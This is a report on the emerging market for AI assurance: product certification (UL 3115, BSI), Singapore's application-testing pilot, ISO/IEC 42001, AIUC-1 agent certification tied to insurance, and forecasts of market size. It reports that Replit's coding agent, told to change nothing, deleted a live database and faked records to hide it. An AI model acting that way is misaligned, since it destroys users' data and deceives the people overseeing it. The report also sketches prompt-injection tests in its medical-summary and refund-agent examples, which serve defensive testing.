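UL's chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, credited the record quarter partly to the energy transition and "electrification of everything". UL very likely earns more from the AI boom through ordinary electrical and fire tests of data centre equipment than through certifying AI. A customer for a certificate like the Qcells one might also need to have batteries, cables and cooling units tested.

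The small scale matters less to UL than it would to a start-up. A document review needs a few specialists and no new laboratory, and UL has plenty of other income. A new firm with twenty specialists, each paid $150,000 a year, would have to sell 60 certificates a year at $50,000 each just to cover their pay. UL announced its first two certificates more than four months after publishing the outline.

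UL also sells related services, including training, advice on responsible development, and verification of specific marketing claims, such as claims about data privacy or whether an algorithm gives reproducible results. Verification of this kind may be easier to sell than a general safety certificate, because the marketing department knows exactly what it is buying.

### Singapore's pilot tested whole applications

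In February 2025, Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that used generative AI with firms that specialise in testing it. TechNode Global reports that 17 organisations from ten industries, including finance and healthcare, took part alongside 16 testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places.

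AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) lists some of the applications, including an airport's virtual assistant, a tool that helps investigate money laundering, an automated fact-checker, a bank's internal chatbot, and a system that summarises medical reports.

The pilot's rules excluded the kind of review that UL does. They required technical testing rather than a check on whether the organisation followed a process. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, not just a demonstration. The tester had to come from outside the organisations that had built or deployed the application, and had to examine the application, not only the foundation model inside it (the large general-purpose model that a company like Google or OpenAI supplies).

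The AI Verify Foundation argues that most work on AI testing concentrates on foundation models, which doesn't tell an organisation enough about an application it depends on. One reason is context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company whose staff use a chatbot to find the holiday policy. The other is complexity, because an application connects the model to databases and other software that can also fail. Suppose an airport assistant has to understand a passenger's question, find the right page, have a current version of it, and report it correctly. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the passenger gets a correct answer about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). Even thorough testing by the model's supplier would not show whether the airport keeps its pages up to date.

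### How a tester could check a medical summary

In the medical application, for example, a hospital might want an outside firm to test a tool that condenses long patient reports into half a page. The tester would first decide with doctors what counts as a serious error. Leaving out a drug allergy or inventing a diagnosis would count, but a clumsy sentence would not. This step probably affects the result more than any other, as Epic's definition of sepsis affected its model.

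The tester then collects perhaps 1,000 old reports, with the patients' names removed, and makes sure that they include difficult ones, such as reports that contradict each other or contain a table. It runs them through the complete application as the hospital has installed it. This should reveal problems that a test of the language model alone would miss, such as hospital software that cuts off the last page of long documents.

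Someone has to compare the summaries with the originals. At six minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take a doctor 100 hours. To save time, testers often have a second language model do the comparison and flag summaries that look wrong. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and the second model flags 80% of those but also 5% of the 980 good ones. It flags 16 bad summaries and 49 good ones, or 65 in total. A tester who reported the share of flagged summaries as the error rate would report 6.5%, when the true rate is 2%.

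The tester can correct the figure if it knows how often the second model is wrong. The formula is (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate), which here gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. But the answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If the tester believes that the false-flag rate is 6% when it is really 5%, the estimated share of summaries with a serious error falls from 2% to 0.7%.

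The only way to learn these rates is for doctors to read a sample themselves. They could check all 65 flagged summaries and 200 of the other 935, which would take about 27 hours. But there is a 38% chance that the 200 would include none of the four errors the second model missed, in which case the doctors might conclude that it misses nothing.

The tester would also try to misuse the tool, for example by hiding in a report an instruction to leave out the patient's history, or by asking for another patient's details. After the supplier fixed the problems, the tester would repeat the tests with new reports, since the supplier may have adjusted the tool to suit the old ones.

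### What Singapore learned, and what followed

One of the pilot's main findings was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from the government's Economic Development Board. The arithmetic of the medical example suggests why, and also suggests that testing applications will be a business with high labour costs. Two or three specialists who spend a month on an application, at $1,500 a day each, cost $60,000 to $90,000, not counting the doctors' time. The tester can reuse its software for the next customer, but a definition of a serious error in a medical report can't be used to test an airport assistant.

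The better language models of late 2026 can do more of the comparison than those of early 2025 could, which will lower the cost. But a hospital still needs an independent reason to trust the model that judges, and people who know the work should decide what counts as harm.

The AI Verify Foundation published a main report and 17 case studies in May 2025. IMDA drew on the pilot for a "starter kit", a set of voluntary guidelines for testing such applications. According to the foundation's *What's next?*, the kit initially covered four risks: hallucination (made-up output), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial attack. A hospital would also need its own criteria, because an omitted allergy is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense. The foundation also planned to build the pilot's lessons into its free testing toolkit and to keep pairing testers with users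 in another form, such as an "assurance clinic". The first members of a second group had already joined.

Free guidelines and software both help and hurt outside testers. A bank that can look up what to test is more likely to start testing and can write clearer requirements for an outside tester, but it can also do more of the work with its own staff. On balance, outside testers will probably get less work on simple chatbots and more on applications where the bank has to convince somebody else.

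The pilot showed that outside firms can test real applications across very different industries. It is weaker evidence that companies will pay for such testing, because a government body recruited and matched the participants. One of the pilot's stated aims was to lay the foundations for "a viable assurance market", so the organisers did not think one existed yet.

### Three schemes from BSI

BSI sells both testing and document review. It launched three AI schemes in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

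The scheme for language models is the closest to Singapore's pilot. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes independent technical testing, against "defined, measurable criteria", of a model a company has adapted for its own purposes. A customer shown the result should ask which criteria were used and what the pass mark was, because a chatbot could do very well on relevance and politeness and still quote the wrong interest rate.

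The second scheme resembles UL 3115. According to BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment*, an assessor judges how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, using as benchmarks ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk, and NIST's voluntary AI risk framework. BSI aims the scheme at the many products that no law requires to be assessed.

Only the third scheme serves a legal duty. It covers biometric systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or claim to recognise emotions. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had temporarily accredited it for this work. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* says that assessors evaluate technical documents, the quality management system and supporting evidence. The law therefore guarantees BSI some customers, but does not ensure that anyone tests their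 systems on new images.

BSI also offers to certify AI agents under AIUC-1, a scheme tied to insurance. Like UL and TÜV SÜD, it sells advice too, so it risks judging its own recommendations. BSI promises on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page not to provide consultancy and certification to the same client where there may be a conflict of interest.

### Certifying the organisation

The broadest of BSI's AI certificates is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), covers topics including leadership, an AI policy, the assignment of roles, and risk assessment. An auditor checks that these exist and that staff follow them. UL draws the same distinction as BSI, describing ISO/IEC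 42001 as a standard for organisations and UL 3115 as one for products.

A company could fully meet the standard and still make Epic's mistake about when sepsis begins. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody will question the definition, but the auditor does not have to check whether it is right. Adams reports in *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* that early adopters want to treat AI risks like any other risk but find them more subjective. Two competent auditors could well disagree about whether a company has taken a subjective risk seriously enough.

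Certifying management systems has considerable commercial advantages over certifying products. A company would spend $1.5 million to certify 30 AI products at $50,000 each, but it needs only one certificate for its management system. Like the Joint Commission, the certifier can sell much the same audit to every customer. Management system certificates normally last three years, with annual audits in between, so they provide more predictable income than a product test that the maker may never repeat.

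Low costs of entry attract competitors, some of them careless. Mark Thirlwell, BSI's global digital director, warned in a BSI statement of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now sets requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. BSI has an interest in this warning, since it was the first certifier to win accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from both the British and Dutch national bodies, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The worry is still reasonable, because a customer who sees two certificates for the same standard cannot easily tell how long each auditor spent on site.

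| Service | What the assessor examines | How | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | One version of a product, for one use | Documents only, as of May 2026 | No |
| Singapore's pilot | A complete application | Technical tests | No |
| BSI, language models | A model that a company has adapted | Technical tests | No |
| BSI, risk management | How a company controls one product's risks | Assessment against risk standards | No |
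| BSI, biometrics | A high-risk biometric system | Documents, quality system and other evidence | Yes, under the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Audit of policies and procedures | No |

Some companies buy both a management certificate and a product test. Corsight, which makes facial recognition software, already held an ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate when it became the first biometric company to complete an earlier BSI service for testing algorithms and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI’s AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation*. BSI ran the software on controlled datasets, looked for bias, and checked how it handled poor-quality input, as Biometric Update reports in *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*.

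Corsight had a good reason to pay for more than a review of its procedures. Users of facial recognition include police forces and transport operators, who have to answer in public if the software misidentifies someone, or misidentifies one ethnic group more often than another. A statement about the supplier's policies would not help them much. Managers who buy cooling systems or office chatbots seldom face such questions, and are more likely to accept whichever certificate the supplier already has.

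## Certification tied to insurance for AI agents

Few certifiers lose money when a product they have approved goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, is trying to change that by selling certificates for AI agents together with insurance against the losses those agents cause. Because the insurance covers an agent's mistakes, AIUC has a reason to test the agent properly before certifying it.

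An AI agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human supervision, for instance by placing orders, moving money or changing software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists some expensive failures. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Replit's coding agent, told to change nothing, deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. Trout works at AIUC, and AIUC's head, Rune Kvist, is a co-author, so the report is partly a case for the company's own business.

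### A standard, an audit and a policy

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

Suppose a shop uses an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. An assessor checking data and privacy might test whether one customer can make the agent reveal another's address. To check security, the assessor might test for prompt injection by hiding an instruction in an email and seeing whether the agent refunds a stranger. Inventing a refund policy would be a reliability failure, while giving abusive or dangerous advice would be a safety failure. Accountability covers who is responsible for the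 agent and whether they can trace what it did. The society category covers wider harm, such as someone using the agent to help with a cyberattack.

Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes three steps in AIUC-1 certification: a review to find gaps, technical tests by AIUC, and the audit. The auditor collects evidence about the vendor's controls and writes the report, then AIUC issues the certificate. Fin, a certified vendor of customer service agents, puts the process at four to ten weeks in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*. Other accredited auditors include the accountancy firms BDO and Grant Thornton, according to Sensiba, a newly accredited auditor. BSI sells the audit of operational controls. AIUC decides who may audit, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 can seek accreditation from an outside body such as UKAS.

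The vendor can then buy insurance from AIUC for losses of up to $50 million. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that vendors whose agents pass the audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

AIUC relies on established insurers to back these policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, describes AIUC's financial stake as a commission plus a contingent commission, which depends on how the insurer's policies turn out. AIUC therefore earns less if certified agents cause many claims, but the insurers bear most of the loss.

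### Testing every three months

The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor needs new technical tests at least every three months. The testing is an advantage over UL 3115, for which UL was reviewing only documents in May 2026. AIUC reviews its standard every quarter and added requirements for voice agents in January 2026.

Even frequent tests leave a good deal of uncertainty. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts to trick the refund agent and all of them fail, the 3/*p* rule that applies to robotaxis gives 95% confidence that such attacks succeed less than 0.3% of the time. A fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts a day might still get up to three refunds a day. The result also does not cover attacks the tester did not think of, and if the vendor switches to a new model the morning after the test, nearly three months may pass before anyone outside the company tests it.

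Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out other limits in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an agent that only answers questions and then sell a version that moves money. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

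### The first customers and the accountants

The speech software company ElevenLabs bought what AIUC called the first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026). KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy firms, has had its own agent certified and lists Fin, the legal software company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable as other certificate holders. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced its certificate in November 2026.

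Most of these companies sell to large businesses whose security staff can block a purchase. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from such businesses helps shape AIUC-1, and KPMG is joining it. The consortium is a source of advice and also clever marketing, because people who helped write a standard are more likely to ask suppliers to meet it.

The group of companies involved is fairly small, however. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that its agents had earned the certificate and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. An auditor could therefore use one certified vendor's software to assess another vendor.

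In October 2026 AIUC gained a much larger sales channel by partnering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA governs SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls, such as those over customer data. The new offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the "first comprehensive, independent review of business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

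Software companies already buy SOC 2 reports because corporate customers ask for them, so the accountants who issue those reports can offer AIUC-1 audits to the same clients. If 300 vendors each paid $50,000 a year, which is a guess, AIUC and the auditors would share $15 million a year. That is more than the likely market for robotaxi audits, and the income is fairly predictable because certificates expire after a year. But Zeltser warns that auditors who promise "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, and AIUC-1 could face the same problem because vendors choose their auditors there too.

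### Insurers that exclude AI losses, and insurers that sell AI cover

Many companies may already have insurance against AI losses without knowing it. If a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up, an ordinary professional liability policy might pay because it does not mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. They charge nothing extra for it and cannot easily tell how much they have sold. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

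Lawsuits have made insurers less willing to leave open whether their policies cover AI. US consumers filed about 800 suits over AI in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Leung and colleagues list AIG and Cincinnati Financial among other insurers that have filed exclusions.

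A smaller group of companies sells cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has done so since 2018 through a product called aiSure. For example, a vendor might promise a bank that its model will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and agree to compensate the bank if the model falls short. Munich Re insures that promise. Armilla, a specialist whose policies are partly backed by the Lloyd's of London market, began selling liability cover in April 2025.

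| Product or wording | What it covers or excludes | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Covers liability for agents' mistakes, including hallucination, data leaks and infringement of intellectual property | Up to $50 million, with an AIUC-1 audit |
| Armilla | Covers liability for model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| Munich Re aiSure | Covers a vendor's guarantee of how well its model performs | A limit for each guarantee, and a price that rises with volume |
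| Coalition | Covers the cost of responding to deepfakes | An addition to a cyber policy |
| Verisk exclusions | Exclude generative AI from general liability policies | Each insurer decides whether to use them |
| W. R. Berkley exclusion | Excludes AI from directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies | Filed in late 2025 |

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the entries where they found a public position, 53% offered cover, 20% excluded the threat, and the rest were unclear. The share with cover is probably too high, because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it and did not examine the contracts. Buyers need to read the contract before they rely on a product page.

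The available cover also does not match the incidents that happen. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven insurance products covered model drift, in which a model slowly gets worse as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, and only three products covered it. Some of this mismatch may come from relying on public reports, because a model that gets slightly worse rarely makes the news.

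### An invented example: 1,000 policies and one shared fault

In this invented example, an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI agents. Each company has a 2% chance of making a claim each year, and each claim costs $250,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $250,000, or $5,000 per policy. The insurer adds a loading of 40% for expenses, risk and profit, so the premium is $7,000. It collects $7 million and expects to pay $5 million for 20 claims.

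If the claims are independent, the insurer is fairly safe. Its premiums cover 28 claims, and it would see more than that in only about one year in 30. Selling more policies makes it safer. With 100 policies at the same price, claims would exceed premiums in about one year in three. With 10,000, this would almost never happen, because it would take over 40% more claims than average.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 companies run their agents on the same language model. The supplier releases a faulty update, and every one of those agents makes a $250,000 mistake before anyone notices. The claims come to $100 million, against $7 million in premiums. In an ordinary year the insurer has $2 million left after claims, so it would need 50 such years to make up the loss, even if it had no expenses. Selling more policies would not help, because with 10,000 policies and the same 40% on one model, the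 fault would cost $1 billion.

The expected cost of such a fault can still be quite low. If it happens once in 100 years on average, it adds $1 million a year to expected claims, or $1,000 per policy. The bigger problem is that the insurer must have about $100 million available at all times in case the fault occurs. If investors require an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds $8 million a year, or $8,000 per policy. The premium rises from $7,000 to $16,000, which many customers would refuse to pay, and half of it pays for capital that the insurer will probably never use.

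Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect many agents, although 400 claims at once is a deliberately severe example. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found that it reinforced people's delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that exposed customer data in every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Many developers keep a backup model from another supplier, which helps in an outage but not when an agent keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers.

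Insurers mostly avoid covering the combined losses when one model fails at many insured companies. They exclude large outages at model suppliers and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers these combined losses. They suggest that companies in the same industry could pool their risks, or that reinsurers could share the largest losses, but insurers would first have to agree on what counts as a single event.

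### What certification can do about each kind of loss

Certification can help with independent losses because the tests may lead a vendor to fix faults, and they help the insurer tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 companies have a 1% chance of a claim and the other half 3%. At $7,000 each, the careful companies pay nearly three times their expected loss of $2,500, so many of them will leave. If they all do, the remaining companies have an expected loss of $7,500 each, and the insurer loses money. Akerlof described this problem in medical insurance. An insurer that can identify the careful companies can charge them $3,500, with the same 40% loading.

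This saving is far too small to pay for certification. A vendor that spends $50,000 a year on tests and audits would save only $3,500 on its premium. A discount matters more to a large company, which would save $100,000 if it got 20% off a $500,000 premium. Most vendors would have to win customers with the certificate to recover its cost, as in other voluntary schemes. Zeltser likewise thinks the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it.

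Certification does much less to reduce correlated losses. All 400 agents in the example could pass every test in March and fail together after an update in April. If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, they may miss it in every certified agent, so relying on one tester could even increase the correlation.

A standard can still limit the losses. If it required human approval before an agent committed more than $50,000, the 400 claims would cost $20 million instead of $100 million. The audit could also record which model each agent uses, so the insurer could cap its customers at 100 per model. With both measures, the fault would cost $5 million, less than a year's premiums at the original price. But when three suppliers serve most of the market, an insurer with such a cap would have to turn many customers away.

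Good records also help an insurer enforce its exclusions. If a policy excludes faults in the supplier's model but covers faults in the vendor's own software, someone has to find out which kind of fault caused the loss. Without logs of the agent's inputs and actions, the insurer and its customer are likely to end up in court.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

AIUC argues more broadly that insurers will push companies to make AI safer, because insurers profit from preventing losses. History offers some support. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. Insurers came to require its mark, and legislators later wrote it into law.

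Trout and colleagues also describe a project on deaths under anaesthesia. As premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. They used the results to develop safer practices, and doctors who followed these got premium discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably contributed, but this is good evidence that insurers can help find safer methods as well as charge for risk.

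AI agents change every few months, so cyber insurance is a closer comparison than insurance for anaesthesia or electrical wiring, which change slowly enough for insurers to learn from past claims. Cyber insurance has a mixed record. For years, insurers relied largely on annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Competition made it hard to insist on better security until ransomware attacks drove premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021. Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and some continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* concludes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers would have needed to reduce risk rather than only price it.

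The evidence from cyber insurance supports a narrower claim than AIUC's, that insurers will require a few cheap measures they can easily check, often after they have lost a lot of money. A rule that agents need approval for large payments fits this description well, unlike a requirement that an agent's judgement be sound.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in a way that encourages firms to reduce them. An insured company may also take more risks because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that insurers can test an AI system cheaply, unlike a nuclear power plant. Even without cheap tests, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in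 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while the estimate in a government report was one in 20,000. Trout adds that even crude prices help, because a company that uses more AI pays more. This is true, but a price based only on use encourages a company to use less AI rather than to use it more carefully.

Insurers can also reduce their losses without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, they provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the customer less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to suffer the same attack again. Trout acknowledges this and considers laws on disclosure and liability the only real remedy. Insurers will therefore need help from legislators to make AI safer. They also have little reason to prevent harm that no customer has to pay for.

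A further objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have something to lose, because claims on certified agents would hurt their insurance business.

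The strength of that reply depends on how AIUC is paid. Suppose it earned 15% of premiums in the invented example, plus 20% of what was left after claims. In an ordinary year it would receive $1.05 million from premiums and $400,000 from the remainder. The shared fault would cost AIUC the $400,000 and the insurers more than $90 million. AIUC would very likely lose the insurers' backing too, which gives it a strong reason to avoid a disaster but a weaker reason to turn away one doubtful customer.

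Insurers could reduce this conflict by choosing and paying the tester, since most of the money at risk is theirs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a related remedy, compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. Insurers with their own capital at stake would then assess developers, instead of certifiers that the developers choose and pay.

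Claims data would be better evidence of whether AIUC-1 works than any of these arguments. As of June 2026, none of the companies selling AI cover had published a detailed record of its losses, and AIUC and Armilla had each been selling such cover for less than two years. If certified agents cause fewer claims than similar uncertified ones, insurers will have good reason to offer larger discounts. But careful vendors are more likely to seek certification, so a difference in claims would not prove that the tests had made the agents safer.

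## Britain's plan for an AI assurance industry, and estimates of its size

The British government wants to build an AI assurance industry. It argues that companies will use AI more readily if someone trustworthy has checked it, and that this checking can become a valuable business. Its model is cyber security, where it values Britain's assurance firms at nearly £4 billion. The plan would help assessors train, prove their skills and develop new methods, but it would not require anyone to hire them.

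### Who the 524 firms are

In November 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, the first official survey of the industry. It estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in Britain, with 12,572 workers and £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services). That is about £80,000 per worker, which is plausible for professional work.

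Most of the 524 firms do not specialise in assurance. They include 225 AI developers, 182 "diversified" firms, 84 specialist assurance companies and 33 "in-house adopters", which are apparently companies that assure the AI they use themselves. The 84 specialists contribute £0.36 billion, or just over a third of the value. The specialists and the developers together employ 96% of the workers. The other 215 firms, 41% of the total, employ about 500 people, or between two and three each.

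The developers' share of the total is harder to interpret because they are the largest group of suppliers and also among the main customers. A developer that sells other companies a tool for testing chatbots clearly belongs in the total. But when a developer tests its own chatbot, an outside assessor cannot compete for that work unless the developer stops doing it. DSIT leaves out charities and universities because they do not provide commercial services, yet it includes the in-house adopters, so the £1.01 billion probably mixes sales with work that firms do for themselves.

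The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published ten months later, acknowledges that independent firms are a relatively small part of the market. It puts the number of British assurance firms at "over 524" in one place and 161 in another, citing the same research for both without explaining the difference.

The estimate that 12,572 people work in AI assurance seems to use a very broad definition of assurance. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counts 86,139 people in AI-related jobs, which would mean about one person in assurance for every seven in AI. Some of those in assurance will be lawyers and consultants whom the sector study does not count, but the ratio still looks too high if assurance means gathering evidence that particular systems are safe.

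DSIT found two main kinds of product: software for assessing AI systems, and advice, training and help with procedures. In late 2024 it found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in Britain. Much of the £1.01 billion is therefore consultancy and software, which a company can sell without giving a verdict on any product. The earlier rough guesses for outside work on robotaxis, AI medical devices, European machine sensors and AI agents total little more than $110 million a year, much less than DSIT's figure for Britain alone.

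The number of specialist firms rose from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84 in a later study, which DSIT treats as a sign of strong growth. Some of the increase surely is growth, but the later study may also have found more firms by searching more widely. The economic analysis behind the figures dates from May 2024, according to an Imperial College London study of the defence and security market, so it describes the industry as it was at least two and a half years ago.

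### Two forecasts for 2035

DSIT forecasts that the industry could reach £6.53 billion of value added by 2035. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the economic analysis, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that this figure assumes growth at a similar rate to the previous five years. To reach it from £1.01 billion in 2024, the industry would have to grow by about 18% a year.

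This is a simple extrapolation from five years that included the launch of ChatGPT and the rush to adopt similar tools. New industries often grow quickly because they start from almost nothing. If growth slowed to 10% a year, the industry would reach only £2.9 billion in 2035.

Frontier Economics and the body of DSIT's report both say the market could reach £6.53 billion even if many of today's barriers remain. The minister's foreword says it could move beyond that figure "if action is taken". On the analysts' account, then, the forecast is roughly the market's size without much government help, and only growth beyond it could be credited to the government's plan.

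The 2025 roadmap raised the forecast to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, which requires growth of about 30% a year, but it does not show the calculation. The forecast now depends on a different condition, the removal of barriers to AI adoption in general. More AI in use would presumably mean more AI to assure. The roadmap's own measures address problems that assessors face, so even if all the measures succeed, there is no particular reason to expect the market to reach £18.8 billion.

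The British AI sector had a value added of £11.8 billion in 2024, according to the sector study. For assurance to reach £18.8 billion while keeping its present ratio to that sector, the sector would have to grow to about £220 billion. The sector's estimated revenue rose by 68% in 2024, but diversified companies accounted for 96% of the increase, and the revenue of dedicated AI companies rose by only 9%. The growth estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of large diversified companies' revenue statisticians attribute to AI.

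DSIT also reports a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between what suppliers now earn and what customers might spend. Its main report does not show how DSIT calculated this range. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how many organisations ought to buy assurance and how much each would pay. If 40,000 organisations each spent £75,000, the total would be £3 billion, and doubling either assumption would double it. This may be why the top of DSIT's range is almost five times the bottom.

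The gap is a poor guide for business planning because possible spending includes spending by organisations that have so far chosen not to buy. It is also a difference in revenue, while the £1.01 billion figure is value added, so adding the two would not give the size of the future market.

### Why global estimates run from $7 billion to $276 billion

Global estimates differ far more. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on why AI assessment lags in poorer countries, notes that projections vary widely with definitions and cites one of $276 billion for 2030. Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size* forecasts $7.44 billion for the same year.

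*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a think-tank paper, brought the larger number into the British debate by using it to argue that Britain should invest heavily in the field. The paper attributes the number to a report on "AI assurance technology" by Juniper Ventures, an American investment firm. Juniper invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that has put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. Juniper therefore has an obvious interest in a large forecast. Grand View Research has a different interest, since it sells its report for $4,950 a copy.

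Juniper's category includes much more than assessment. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list five areas: aligning AI systems with their developers' goals, securing AI systems and the hardware they run on, auditing tools, risk management tools, and authentication of AI-generated content. Their examples include tamper-proof enclosures for chips, watermarks for images, and moderation of AI-generated content. Chip enclosures are a security product, and buyers would not normally regard them as evidence that a medical device or a robot is safe.

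But the breadth of the definition cannot by itself explain the difference, because both forecasts start from similar amounts. Juniper puts the market at $1.63 billion in 2023. Grand View Research expects growth of 21.6% a year from 2025 to 2030, which implies a market of about $2.8 billion in 2025. If Juniper's market grew at Grand View's rate, it would reach $6.4 billion in 2030, slightly less than Grand View's own forecast. To reach $276 billion, it would have to more than double each year, on average, for seven years.

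The definition matters mainly because it includes products that hardly anyone can buy yet. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say the category covers technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy". Such products add almost nothing to the market in 2023 but can add any amount to a forecast for 2030. Grand View's forecast of 21.6% annual growth allows for much less revenue from them.

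*AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, from the research firm Forrester, predicts that companies will spend $15.8 billion on off-the-shelf AI governance software in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. This implies a total of about $226 billion, which is less than Juniper's forecast for assurance. Juniper also counts hardware and services, and AI spending has grown faster than many people expected in 2024, but it still seems unlikely that customers will spend more on assuring AI than on the software itself.

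Gartner (2026), another research firm, estimates only the market for securing AI against attack. It forecasts that this market will reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% on 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

| Forecast | What it counts | Size | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Value added by British suppliers, including AI developers | £6.53 billion in 2035 | About 18% |
| UK government roadmap | British assurance, if barriers to AI adoption fall | £18.8 billion in 2035 | About 30% |
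| Juniper Ventures | Five kinds of technology worldwide, some not yet invented | $276 billion in 2030 | About 108% |
| Grand View Research | AI trust, risk and security management worldwide | $7.44 billion in 2030 | 21.6% |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software worldwide | $15.8 billion in 2030 | 30% |
| Gartner | Securing AI | $7.7 billion in 2028 | About 60% in the last year |

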